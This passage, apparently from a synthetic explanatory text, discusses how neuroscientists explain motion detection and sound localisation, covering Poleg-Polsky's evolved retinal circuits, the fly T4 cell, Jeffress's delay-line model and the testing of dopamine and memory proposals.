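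Poleg-Polsky searched for other solutions by evolving circuits that feed a model retinal neuron, much as Thompson evolved a chip circuit to tell two tones apart. One result was the classic solution, in which the inputs differ in speed. In another, the inputs all had the same speed but responded to areas of different sizes. The first kind had a direction selectivity of 23.8 per cent and the second 22.1 per cent. Circuits that also had inhibition did much better. Poleg-Polsky identified eight basic strategies in all, four of them new.

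Poleg-Polsky's results suggest that researchers succeeded in explaining motion detection even though it has more possible mechanisms than they had considered. The usual experiments would miss some of the mechanisms they hadn't considered, because those experiments look for differences in timing between the inputs. The explanation of the fly's T4 cell survives this problem because researchers identified the cell's inputs in a wiring diagram, measured the speed of each one, and then changed a molecule that the proposed mechanism needed, rather than relying on the cell's output.

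Jeffress gave the circuit a well-specified job and made distinct predictions, but he was wrong about mammals. McAlpine could discover the error because Jeffress's model predicted an even spread of preferred delays, and the actual spread was uneven. Dopamine research had an equally distinct prediction about what the neurons would do, but the recordings tested only the error signal, which several learning rules can produce. Gallistel and King's proposal is harder to test because it does not identify the molecule that stores the ant's distance or predict what would happen if someone altered it.

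Good tools mattered as much as good ideas. Hassenstein and Reichardt's model was precise from the start, but researchers could not connect it to T4 cells until they could record from very small cells and silence one type at a time. The new strategies for detecting motion still need similar tests. Poleg-Polsky notes that recordings from cells feeding one kind of direction-selective neuron in the mammalian retina have already shown both differences that his circuits use. Along the preferred direction, the inputs become faster and the areas they respond to become larger.
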